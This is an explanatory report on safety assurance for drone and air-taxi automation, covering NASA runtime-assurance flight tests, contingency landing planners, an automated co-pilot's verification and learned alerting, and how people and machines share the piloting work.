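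Researchers began flights at NASA Langley in August 2021, flying an eight-rotor drone over an empty range to which they had added virtual buildings and crowds. Ancel and colleagues count 61 flights up to July 2022 in which the system only recorded what it would have done, and another 54 up to October 2023 in which it sent commands to the autopilot. *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller set of 12 recording-only flights and nine active ones, and lists Neogi as a contributor but not an author.

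The autopilot had few modes to choose from, so the flights used three actions:

| Condition | Limit in the tests | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure limits of 6 satellites and 10 metres of position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost pilot radio link | Signal below a minimum pulse length | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
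| Obstacle nearby | Within 15 metres | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control over people | Depends on likelihood and expected casualties | None, assigned landing or immediate landing | Follows the action |

For the last row, the software predicted where the drone would hit the ground if it fell. It then estimated the chance of a casualty from the number of people there, how many were likely to be indoors, and the energy of the impact. To test this, the researchers entered a strong wind instead of damaging any motors. The wind kept the estimated likelihood of losing control high, while the severity varied with the virtual crowds.

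Flight 97 shows how the priorities worked. The drone twice came too close to a virtual building, and the system commanded a hover each time. When the drone later approached a crowd and a building together, the system chose the assigned landing over the hover. When the drone was between two buildings and over a denser crowd, the system commanded an immediate landing. This followed the table, but it could have brought the drone down among the people the system was supposed to protect. The pilot took control within seconds, as after every manoeuvre, so that the flight could continue to the next test point. The flights were not intended to test how well the autopilot flew after changing mode.

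During Flight 115, the drone's telemetry signal weakened as it neared a virtual building, and the autopilot's own failsafe started an unplanned return before the research system had issued any command. When one aircraft has two sets of emergency rules, someone has to make sure they do not conflict. NASA planned tests in 2024 on coordinating such functions, including a system that detects and avoids other aircraft.

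The software produced results at least once a second, and the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. Ancel and colleagues conclude that the flights in virtual surroundings verified the system well but did not fully validate it. The system largely did what its designers had specified, but the flights could not establish that the specification was right for a real city.

In the flights, Ancel and colleagues checked whether the system chose the expected action. They cite the 2022 paper for its architecture, but they did not measure Assurance Efficacy or report a value for it. To measure it, they would also have had to estimate how much risk remained with and without that action in the same conditions.

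### Hazards that nobody put in the table

A monitor can only check a property that someone has specified, so it misses the "unknown unknowns" that worried McCormick and colleagues. Looking for anything unusual is a partial remedy. Moore and colleagues describe software that learns from normal flights how measurements such as speed, vibration and battery voltage vary together, then scores new data by their distance from that pattern. They applied it to archived data from 178 flights. The scores for one drone, Charlotte, rose steadily over the flights before a fault ended its service life. A monitor like this might have prompted an inspection even though nobody had specified the fault.

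The evidence is thin, however. The researchers ran the analysis after the flights. Another drone had no written flight notes, so they decided themselves which of its manoeuvres counted as abnormal. An anomaly score also does not identify a safe response. A strange vibration could require an immediate landing if a rotor is failing, or no action if a sensor is loose.

Combinations of known hazards are another difficulty. Four hazards can form 11 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Moore and colleagues tested each hazard type separately but only some of the combinations. A priority list can select an action for every combination, but the most urgent action on the list may be a poor one in that location, as the landing between the two buildings suggests. Ancel and colleagues report that NASA was studying whether machine learning could balance safety and efficiency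 better than fixed rules, which are easier to assure but less flexible.

### Finding somewhere to land

Some simple safeguards for small drones don't work for air taxis. Terminating the flight of an empty drone may be acceptable as a last resort, but with five people on board it would be an accident. Hovering drains a weak battery further. After a failure, a passenger aircraft usually has to land at a suitable site, and software may have to find both the site and the route.

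*Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024) divides contingency management into planning possible responses, choosing one and executing it. The small drone chose from responses that engineers had planned before takeoff. Neogi co-wrote two papers on doing more of the contingency management in flight. The first, a 2021 conference paper with Ella Atkins and others, is about assured contingency landing management. The second, a 2025 journal paper led by Kim, is about verifying its performance at runtime. The Assurance Efficacy study built on the 2021 paper, and its acknowledgments credit Atkins with helping to develop the concept.

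Atkins and H. Emre Tekaslan then developed landing planners without Neogi as a co-author. In *Gradient Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2025) consider an aircraft that has lost all thrust and must glide. They use a Cessna 182 as a stand-in for a four-passenger air taxi flying on its wings. The planner tries possible manoeuvres from the aircraft's current position, height and direction, and scores each by its descent angle, the distance left, its alignment with the runway and the number of people below.

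The planner targets a descent angle halfway between the shallowest possible and the steepest permitted. The shallowest glide covers the most distance but leaves the aircraft close to a stall if a gust hits it. Population matters only below a certain height, since an aircraft high above a neighbourhood will glide well past it. If the emergency starts higher up, the planner finds a low-risk place to circle and lose altitude.

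Tekaslan and Atkins tested this planner on random cases over Long Island. They assumed that the wind was steady and known, that a landing site was within reach, and that other aircraft would keep out of the way. Their next study, *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026), drops the last assumption and adds traffic routes, helicopter corridors and no-fly zones around Washington, D.C. They use traffic from 29 January 2025, the day an airliner and a helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport. They measure airspace risk as flight time weighted by traffic density, so one second at the highest density counts the same as two seconds at half that density.

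They simulated 1,000 engine failures and compared the search with a simpler geometric planner, which joins turns and straight lines. The search found no path in time in 18 cases and the geometric planner found none in seven, but at least one of them found a path in every case. In the 975 cases that both solved, the search's path had lower airspace risk in 621, the geometric planner's path had lower risk in 95, and the two were about equal in 259. In the most favourable case, the search reduced the exposure from 79.8 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

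The search took 2.9 seconds on average to plan a route to the preferred site, and 28 seconds at worst. The time limit was three seconds, roughly what is needed to stabilise the aircraft after an engine failure. Within that limit, the search had a 62% chance of producing a better route than the geometric planner. When it also had to account for people on the ground, that chance fell to 36%. The geometric planner almost always finds a path in well under a second, so it can act as a fallback, much like the simple function in a Simplex architecture.

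The combined test also has the two-hazard problem from Assurance Efficacy. Tekaslan and Atkins add the two risks with a weight of 0.9075 for airspace and 0.0925 for the ground, which they derive from the average density of each. In one case, the search reduced airspace risk from the geometric route's 5.6 seconds to 0.32 but raised ground risk from 27.6 to 148. The geometric route therefore has the lower weighted total, about 7.6 against 14 for the search. But the weights do not reflect how many people a collision or a crash would kill.

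Both studies are simulations, and the Washington planner uses past traffic rather than live positions. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) extends this work to coordination with other aircraft, using the separation standard for when two aircraft are "well clear" of each other. All three studies deal with gliding flight, so they do not help an air taxi that loses thrust in a hover.

### Responding without a prepared rule

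A landing planner still starts from a known type of emergency. In *Intelligent Contingency Management for Urban Air Mobility* (2021), Gregory, Acheson, Neogi and ten colleagues wanted aircraft to handle situations that nobody had anticipated. They considered existing rule-based methods inadequate for autonomous flight in a crowded city. Their proposed system combines deterministic and learning algorithms to assess what the aircraft can still do, predict its future state, and then continue, change or end the mission. After a rotor failure, for example, it might estimate the remaining range and divert to a closer vertiport.

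Neogi's part of the work, done with Jon Holbrook, drew on how people already recover from unexpected events. The team wrote such strategies as rules in Soar and checked seven requirements with the verification tool Uppaal, two tools that Neogi had presented together in 2019. One requirement concerned impasses, in which the agent's rules do not settle what to do next and it has to learn a way forward. Uppaal took about 21 seconds to check that requirement, and at most 24 over 1,000 runs. These times do not measure how quickly the agent would react, and the result applies to a model of the agent rather than an aircraft in flight.

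This approach conflicts with the conditions for runtime assurance. A hover command is simple enough to verify but helps in few emergencies. A system that can interpret new situations and invent responses could handle many more, but it would be about as hard to verify as the function it is meant to back up. If engineers cannot assure it to the required level, it cannot serve as the trusted mitigation and needs its own safeguard.

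Gregory (2025), in *(Autonomous) Intelligent Contingency Management*, describes limiting the problem by letting software learn only while a separate controller keeps the aircraft stable. In Gregory's example, two of eight rotors fail in cruise and the aircraft becomes unstable. Adaptive control compensates for the change without first identifying its cause, keeping the aircraft stable long enough for other software to work out which rotors have failed and plan a new route. Gregory also reports research by Gahlawat and colleagues in which eight of ten simulated runs ended in a collision under a basic controller. Adding adaptive control guaranteed safety within their mathematical model but made movement cautious. Learning then improved performance while preserving the guarantee.

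Controllers like these can tolerate some faults that nobody specified, because they respond to the aircraft's motion, whatever its cause. They cannot restore control that the remaining rotors cannot physically provide, and stabilizing an aircraft does not determine where it should land. Gregory points out that simulations have a similar limit, since designers cannot test unusual cases they left out of the simulation's requirements.

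## What happens to safety when people do less of the flying?

When something happens in flight that no designer foresaw, the pilot usually has to recover from it. Neogi and her colleagues focus their May 2025 paper on this ability, which they call resilience. Her co-authors are Graydon, Jon Holbrook and Jeffrey Maddalon of NASA and Frank McCormick, a retired certification specialist. A resilient system keeps working even when nobody has fully listed the conditions it might meet. The team argues that people now supply most of this resilience and that researchers know little about how they do it. Moving tasks from people to machines could therefore remove it, and nobody could predict the effect.

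They cite a 2013 report by an FAA-industry working group on major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of the incidents. In over 45% of those cases, the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction. Multiplying the two figures suggests that in about a quarter of the incidents, pilots dealt with a malfunction for which they had no instructions.

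The sample contains only successes, so it can't show how often pilots fail or cause the trouble themselves. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, gave figures for commercial flights more broadly in a keynote covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She said something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal flights, and pilots usually handle it quietly. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it. Investigators study accidents closely, but they have little to study when a crew fixes a fault and lands on time. Until researchers study those flights, nobody can tell whether a machine that prevents pilot errors would also prevent a larger number of rescues by pilots.

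Automating one task could also remove a pilot's chance to catch a problem and prevent an accident. In a hypothetical example, a pilot who sets an air taxi's power by hand notices that it needs more power than usual to hold its speed, and suspects a damaged rotor. If automation sets the power instead, it adds the extra power by itself and the pilot loses that clue.

Designers often divide work by asking whether people or machines are better at each task, an approach associated with a 1951 report by Paul Fitts and others. Neogi and colleagues object that this ignores how tasks depend on each other and treats human ability as fixed, whatever the design. Pritchett cited the same report for the claim that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues take the finding to cover only *passive* monitoring, which would mean that better tasks and displays could improve a pilot's performance. Pritchett's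 complaint was about having to "sit and stare", so the two positions are closer than they appear.

### Authority without responsibility

If an air taxi switches itself into a hover mode as it slows to land, the automation has the authority to carry out the manoeuvre, but the pilot is responsible for the outcome. This authority–responsibility mismatch gives the pilot the extra task of watching the automation closely enough to step in. How hard that is depends on the design. A mode that engages by itself below a certain speed might surprise the pilot, whereas one that brakes towards a chosen hover point gives the pilot something to check it against.

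US rules make such mismatches hard to avoid. The pilot in command, even a remote one, is legally responsible for the flight however much automation the aircraft uses. As Pritchett put it, pilots can delegate authority and take it back, but they cannot delegate responsibility. ASTM has explored whether operators and manufacturers could share accountability as autonomy grows. Sharing it might be fairer to pilots after an accident, but someone would still have to monitor the automation during the flight.

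### Sixty flights and a weak battery

NASA funded three research teams to study new ways to divide work between people and machines. Pritchett's group at Penn State, working with Iowa State, modelled a business that delivers cookies by drone. In one simulated day, five electric vehicles flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, while several simulated agents shared the work. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight unless an agent noticed.

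Wherever one agent had authority over a task and another was responsible for it, the software could generate a monitoring task. The researchers varied how thorough the monitoring was, when it took place and what each agent knew. No form of monitoring detected the battery perfectly, and the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed considerably with the timing and with which agents had which information. A check made before the day's flights, for example, can't use data from those flights.

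Monitoring also took effort, and when the workload rose, agents postponed checks until it was too late for the checks to help. A missed check usually has no consequences, so nobody notices it. Airlines counter this with crew resource management, which makes cross-checking an explicit duty. Neogi and colleagues think new operations may need something similar.

The simulated agents followed rules and did not get bored, mistrust readings or invent workarounds, so the model can't predict how well real operators would do under a division of work that looks good in simulation. It can still identify divisions that make good monitoring impossible, since even a diligent agent can't use information it never receives. The case study covered only one kind of fault.

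### A pilot's automated partner

Collins Aerospace worked with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology on an automated co-pilot for a passenger tiltrotor, with a qualified airline pilot on board. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes two scenarios. In one, tall buildings distort satellite positioning. The co-pilot detects that the position disagrees with two other sensors and warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the pilot calls off the landing and the co-pilot proposes alternatives. The pilot makes the final decision in both. The paper cites a 2016 paper by Neogi, on dividing tasks between people and automation, for the term "increasingly autonomous system".

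The team wrote down what the pilot and the co-pilot must each do. They then used a tool called AGREE to prove that the pair would have certain properties if both met their requirements. One property is that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot rejects the warning about it. To check the co-pilot itself, the team translated its Soar rules into the language of another verification tool, nuXmv.

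This work exposed nine errors. In one, the co-pilot recommended a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable. The translation also had faults, and at one stage a wrongly declared variable made the tool confirm false statements. The co-pilot and the AGREE model were developed in parallel, so some requirements had no exact equivalent in the software, and the team checked the closest version it could write.

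The proofs also assumed that the pilot always responds. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Neogi co-wrote, examined what happens when the pilot does not. Two requirements for the team then failed. One stated only that the pilot responds. The other failure was more serious, because the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor while a reliable one was available.

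In Ganeriwala and colleagues' new design, the co-pilot can change sensors by itself if the pilot hasn't responded within five seconds and the error is large enough that the co-pilot must always raise an alert. This handles the case where the pilot doesn't respond, but it creates an authority–responsibility mismatch. A pilot who knows the co-pilot is wrong but is busy for six seconds would have to notice the change and reverse it. The researchers ran the automatic change in a flight simulator but report no proof that covers it.

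### What the alerting function learned

The project also taught the co-pilot how early a pilot wants to hear about a doubtful sensor. The learning program received a reward when its decision to alert matched a scripted pilot's preferences and a penalty when it did not. Neogi and colleagues report that the scores settled after about 35 of 50 trials, near 1.70 for the rule to alert and −1.60 for the rule not to. The program uses these scores to choose between actions, and they are not probabilities that a sensor has failed.

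The result depended on the starting values, and a different rule for stopping training could have produced a different threshold. Neogi and colleagues describe ending training as "more an art than a science". They also report fewer false alarms when the function learned separate preferences for each type of error and each phase of flight.

A function that learns a pilot's preferences can learn bad ones. If the pilot keeps rejecting correct alerts, the co-pilot will learn not to raise an alert about a faulty sensor. The designers limit the harm with fixed rules, much as runtime assurance limits an untrusted planner. The co-pilot never raises an alert for a normal error and always raises one for a safety-critical error, so learning affects only the two bands in between. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved each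 requirement for the co-pilot with the learning function added, though this does not establish that the learned threshold is a good one.

The evidence that the co-pilot learned the right preferences is mixed. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe the scripted pilot's preferences in two ways, and under both, the co-pilot should not warn about low-level errors in the inertial sensor. Yet its score for giving that warning was 0.95, which they interpret as confidence in giving it. Nobody tested the function with real pilots, who might change their minds or reject an alert because they are busy.

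### When harmless commands combine

A proof cannot cover a situation that the model leaves out. Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State developed STPA+, an extension of the hazard analysis STPA, to find such omissions before verification begins. It looks for wrongly defined safety constraints, controllers with a poor model of what they control, and badly designed controllers. It should give the verifier a better model, but Neogi and colleagues maintain that no design process will find every hazard in a complex system.

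MIT's project, led by Nancy Leveson, dealt with hazards that arise between teammates. Suppose a pilot and an automated system both detect an aircraft ahead. Either could climb to avoid it, but each leaves the manoeuvre to the other. Either could safely have waited if the other had acted. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) outline an extension of STPA that examines combinations of commands.

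With two controllers and two possible commands each, the analyst must consider 2⁴ = 16 combinations of giving and withholding commands. With three controllers and four commands each, there are 2¹² = 4,096, not counting the order in which the controllers act. The researchers developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search.

The analyst then uses nine "dynamics" of teamwork, such as sharing authority, transferring it, and letting members join or leave the team, to examine how each unsafe combination could come about. Kopeikin and colleagues used the dynamics to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, from formation flying to a ground station that assists a single airline pilot. Designs that had not entered service showed more of the dynamics than those already in use.

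The researchers warn that their sample does not represent all systems. They found most of the examples while reading about teamwork, and that literature probably overrepresents ambitious concepts, so the difference may partly reflect where they looked. The classification still shows that designers are proposing systems with each of the nine dynamics. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, found causes that an earlier analysis of a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft had missed.

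### When the pilot cannot help

In an m:N operation, where m people are responsible for N aircraft, two aircraft may need the same person at once. Suppose one pilot supervises all of them and each needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. With three aircraft, two or more would need the pilot at once 0.7% of the time. That rises to about 9% with ten aircraft and 26% with twenty. These figures are invented, and assuming independence makes them optimistic, because a thunderstorm or a failed data link can affect many aircraft at once.

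Too little work is also a problem because it can slow an operator's response. Neogi and colleagues want displays that keep operators engaged without overloading them, and shared data so that team members can pass tasks to each other. The FAA already allows some m:N flights with small drones through case-by-case waivers. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals to move gradually towards riskier operations, and suggest judging the multi-aircraft system as a whole.

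Even a pilot responsible for only one aircraft may be unable to help in an emergency. If the flight controls of an eight-rotor aircraft fail catastrophically, it is unclear what the pilot could do. In less extreme emergencies, the pilot still needs time, a good understanding of the situation and skills that have not faded. If any of these is missing, safety analysts may not be able to count on the pilot's response in a hazard analysis.

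Automation can weaken all three. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018) describes a limited experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow things down when uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident. Brinkmann reports Pritchett's warning that pilots who only monitor may lose their skills. Pritchett wants automation that can detect when it is reaching its limits and signal for help. That would help with problems the automation can recognise, but it may miss an unforeseen failure.

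Neogi and colleagues now expect eVTOL flight controls to rely on people for resilience for the foreseeable future. This seems to conflict with the earlier concept of operations that Neogi co-wrote, in which "responsible" automation must not depend on a pilot to rescue it. The two positions are compatible if the automation must handle every foreseen failure alone and the pilot remains available for unforeseen ones.

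But that reserve costs money, because the pilot needs practice, training and displays that show what the automation is doing. Cheaper training was one of the reasons for simplifying the controls. If the safety case does not count the pilot's contribution, a company could cut the training without changing the calculated risk. A regulator that wants pilots to keep this ability would therefore have to require it separately.

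In the slides for their 2025 paper, Neogi and colleagues allow for the alternative of reproducing human resilience by other means. They recommend fallbacks that work differently from the main system, warning that "design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive". Such a fallback is less likely to share an undiscovered fault with the main controls. It might bring a damaged air taxi down under control, but it couldn't improvise if every planned landing site were closed.

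### Who should face the unknown risks first?

Because research will not find every hazard in advance, Neogi and colleagues propose starting with public-good missions such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief. They say the people exposed to unknown risks should benefit substantially, and operators should collect data that could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. They leave ethics outside the paper's scope, so they do not discuss who should decide or what the people exposed are owed.

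There is a good case for the principle. A family cut off by floodwater gets something in return for the risk, while most people living under a commuter route do not. But someone stranded on a roof can hardly refuse a rescue, so accepting one is poor evidence that the risk was reasonable. Whether it was depends largely on the alternative. If no helicopter can reach the family, an unproven aircraft only has to be better than waiting. If a helicopter is available, sending the unproven aircraft to gather data would put the family at risk for the benefit of future passengers.

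Firefighters on the ground and pilots of other aircraft would share the risk. They may be better informed than the people they rescue, but their jobs may make it hard to refuse the risk. It would be fairer to start with supply flights that carry nobody and stay clear of people, and to publish the incident data before carrying survivors. Even good data would only partly answer the questions about air taxis, since emergency missions have specialist crews and different traffic.

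### Research, standards and experience

Neogi and colleagues hold that nobody can write standards for new human–machine teams until basic research establishes what the standards should contain. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025), a companion memorandum by the same five authors, includes the assurance of learning components among the subjects that need research.

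Companies are already working around that gap. At a 2026 AIAA panel covered by Aerospace America, Brandon Suarez explained why Reliable Robotics, which is automating the single-engine Cessna Caravan turboprop, keeps AI out of flight-critical software. He called certifying AI "basically a non-starter" for a startup, because the startup would have no rules or standards to follow. Reliable Robotics uses conventional code and algorithms, which its engineers can explain to a certifier.

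This supports the claim that research has to come first for learning software. But leaving out AI does not settle how people and machines should share the work. In a 2023 demonstration, a remote pilot controlled the Caravan from 50 miles away. Even if the code is conventional, someone still has to find out what a pilot at that distance can notice and correct.

Neogi and colleagues draw on Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* to distinguish explanations for accident investigators, for engineers debugging a system and for its users. An explanation may lead a pilot to trust the automation without showing that the automation is trustworthy.

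Anna Dietrich, a standards expert on the same panel, suggested certifying autonomous flight managers by experience, as pilots are. Participants in the 2016 workshop had made a similar suggestion, that machines be licensed for demonstrated skill. Dietrich added that there is no agreed figure for how reliable people in these systems should be, which makes it hard to set a standard for machines.

Flying hours alone would be weak evidence that an autonomous system is safe. If an autonomous flight manager completed 1,500 hours, the usual minimum for a US airline pilot, without a serious failure, examiners could conclude with 95% confidence only that serious failures happen less than about once per 500 hours, assuming they occur at random. Examiners can trust a person with that record because they know a lot about how people learn and can infer from a few manoeuvres how a pilot will handle others,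 but they have no comparable basis for judging a new kind of machine.

Flight hours from identical aircraft could be added together. If a thousand aircraft each flew 3,000 hours without a serious failure, that would support a failure rate below about one per million hours. But any undiscovered mistake would be present in every aircraft, and a software update could make much of the record irrelevant.

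Dietrich also favoured "fail-functional" designs, in which a simple, mature core flies the aircraft home if the higher-level autonomy fails. Such designs resemble the Simplex architecture and could limit the danger while a flight manager gains experience. Some of that experience could come from emergency missions. Part of the research that Neogi and colleagues want done before standards are set would then happen in service, and regulators would need interim rules for those flights.
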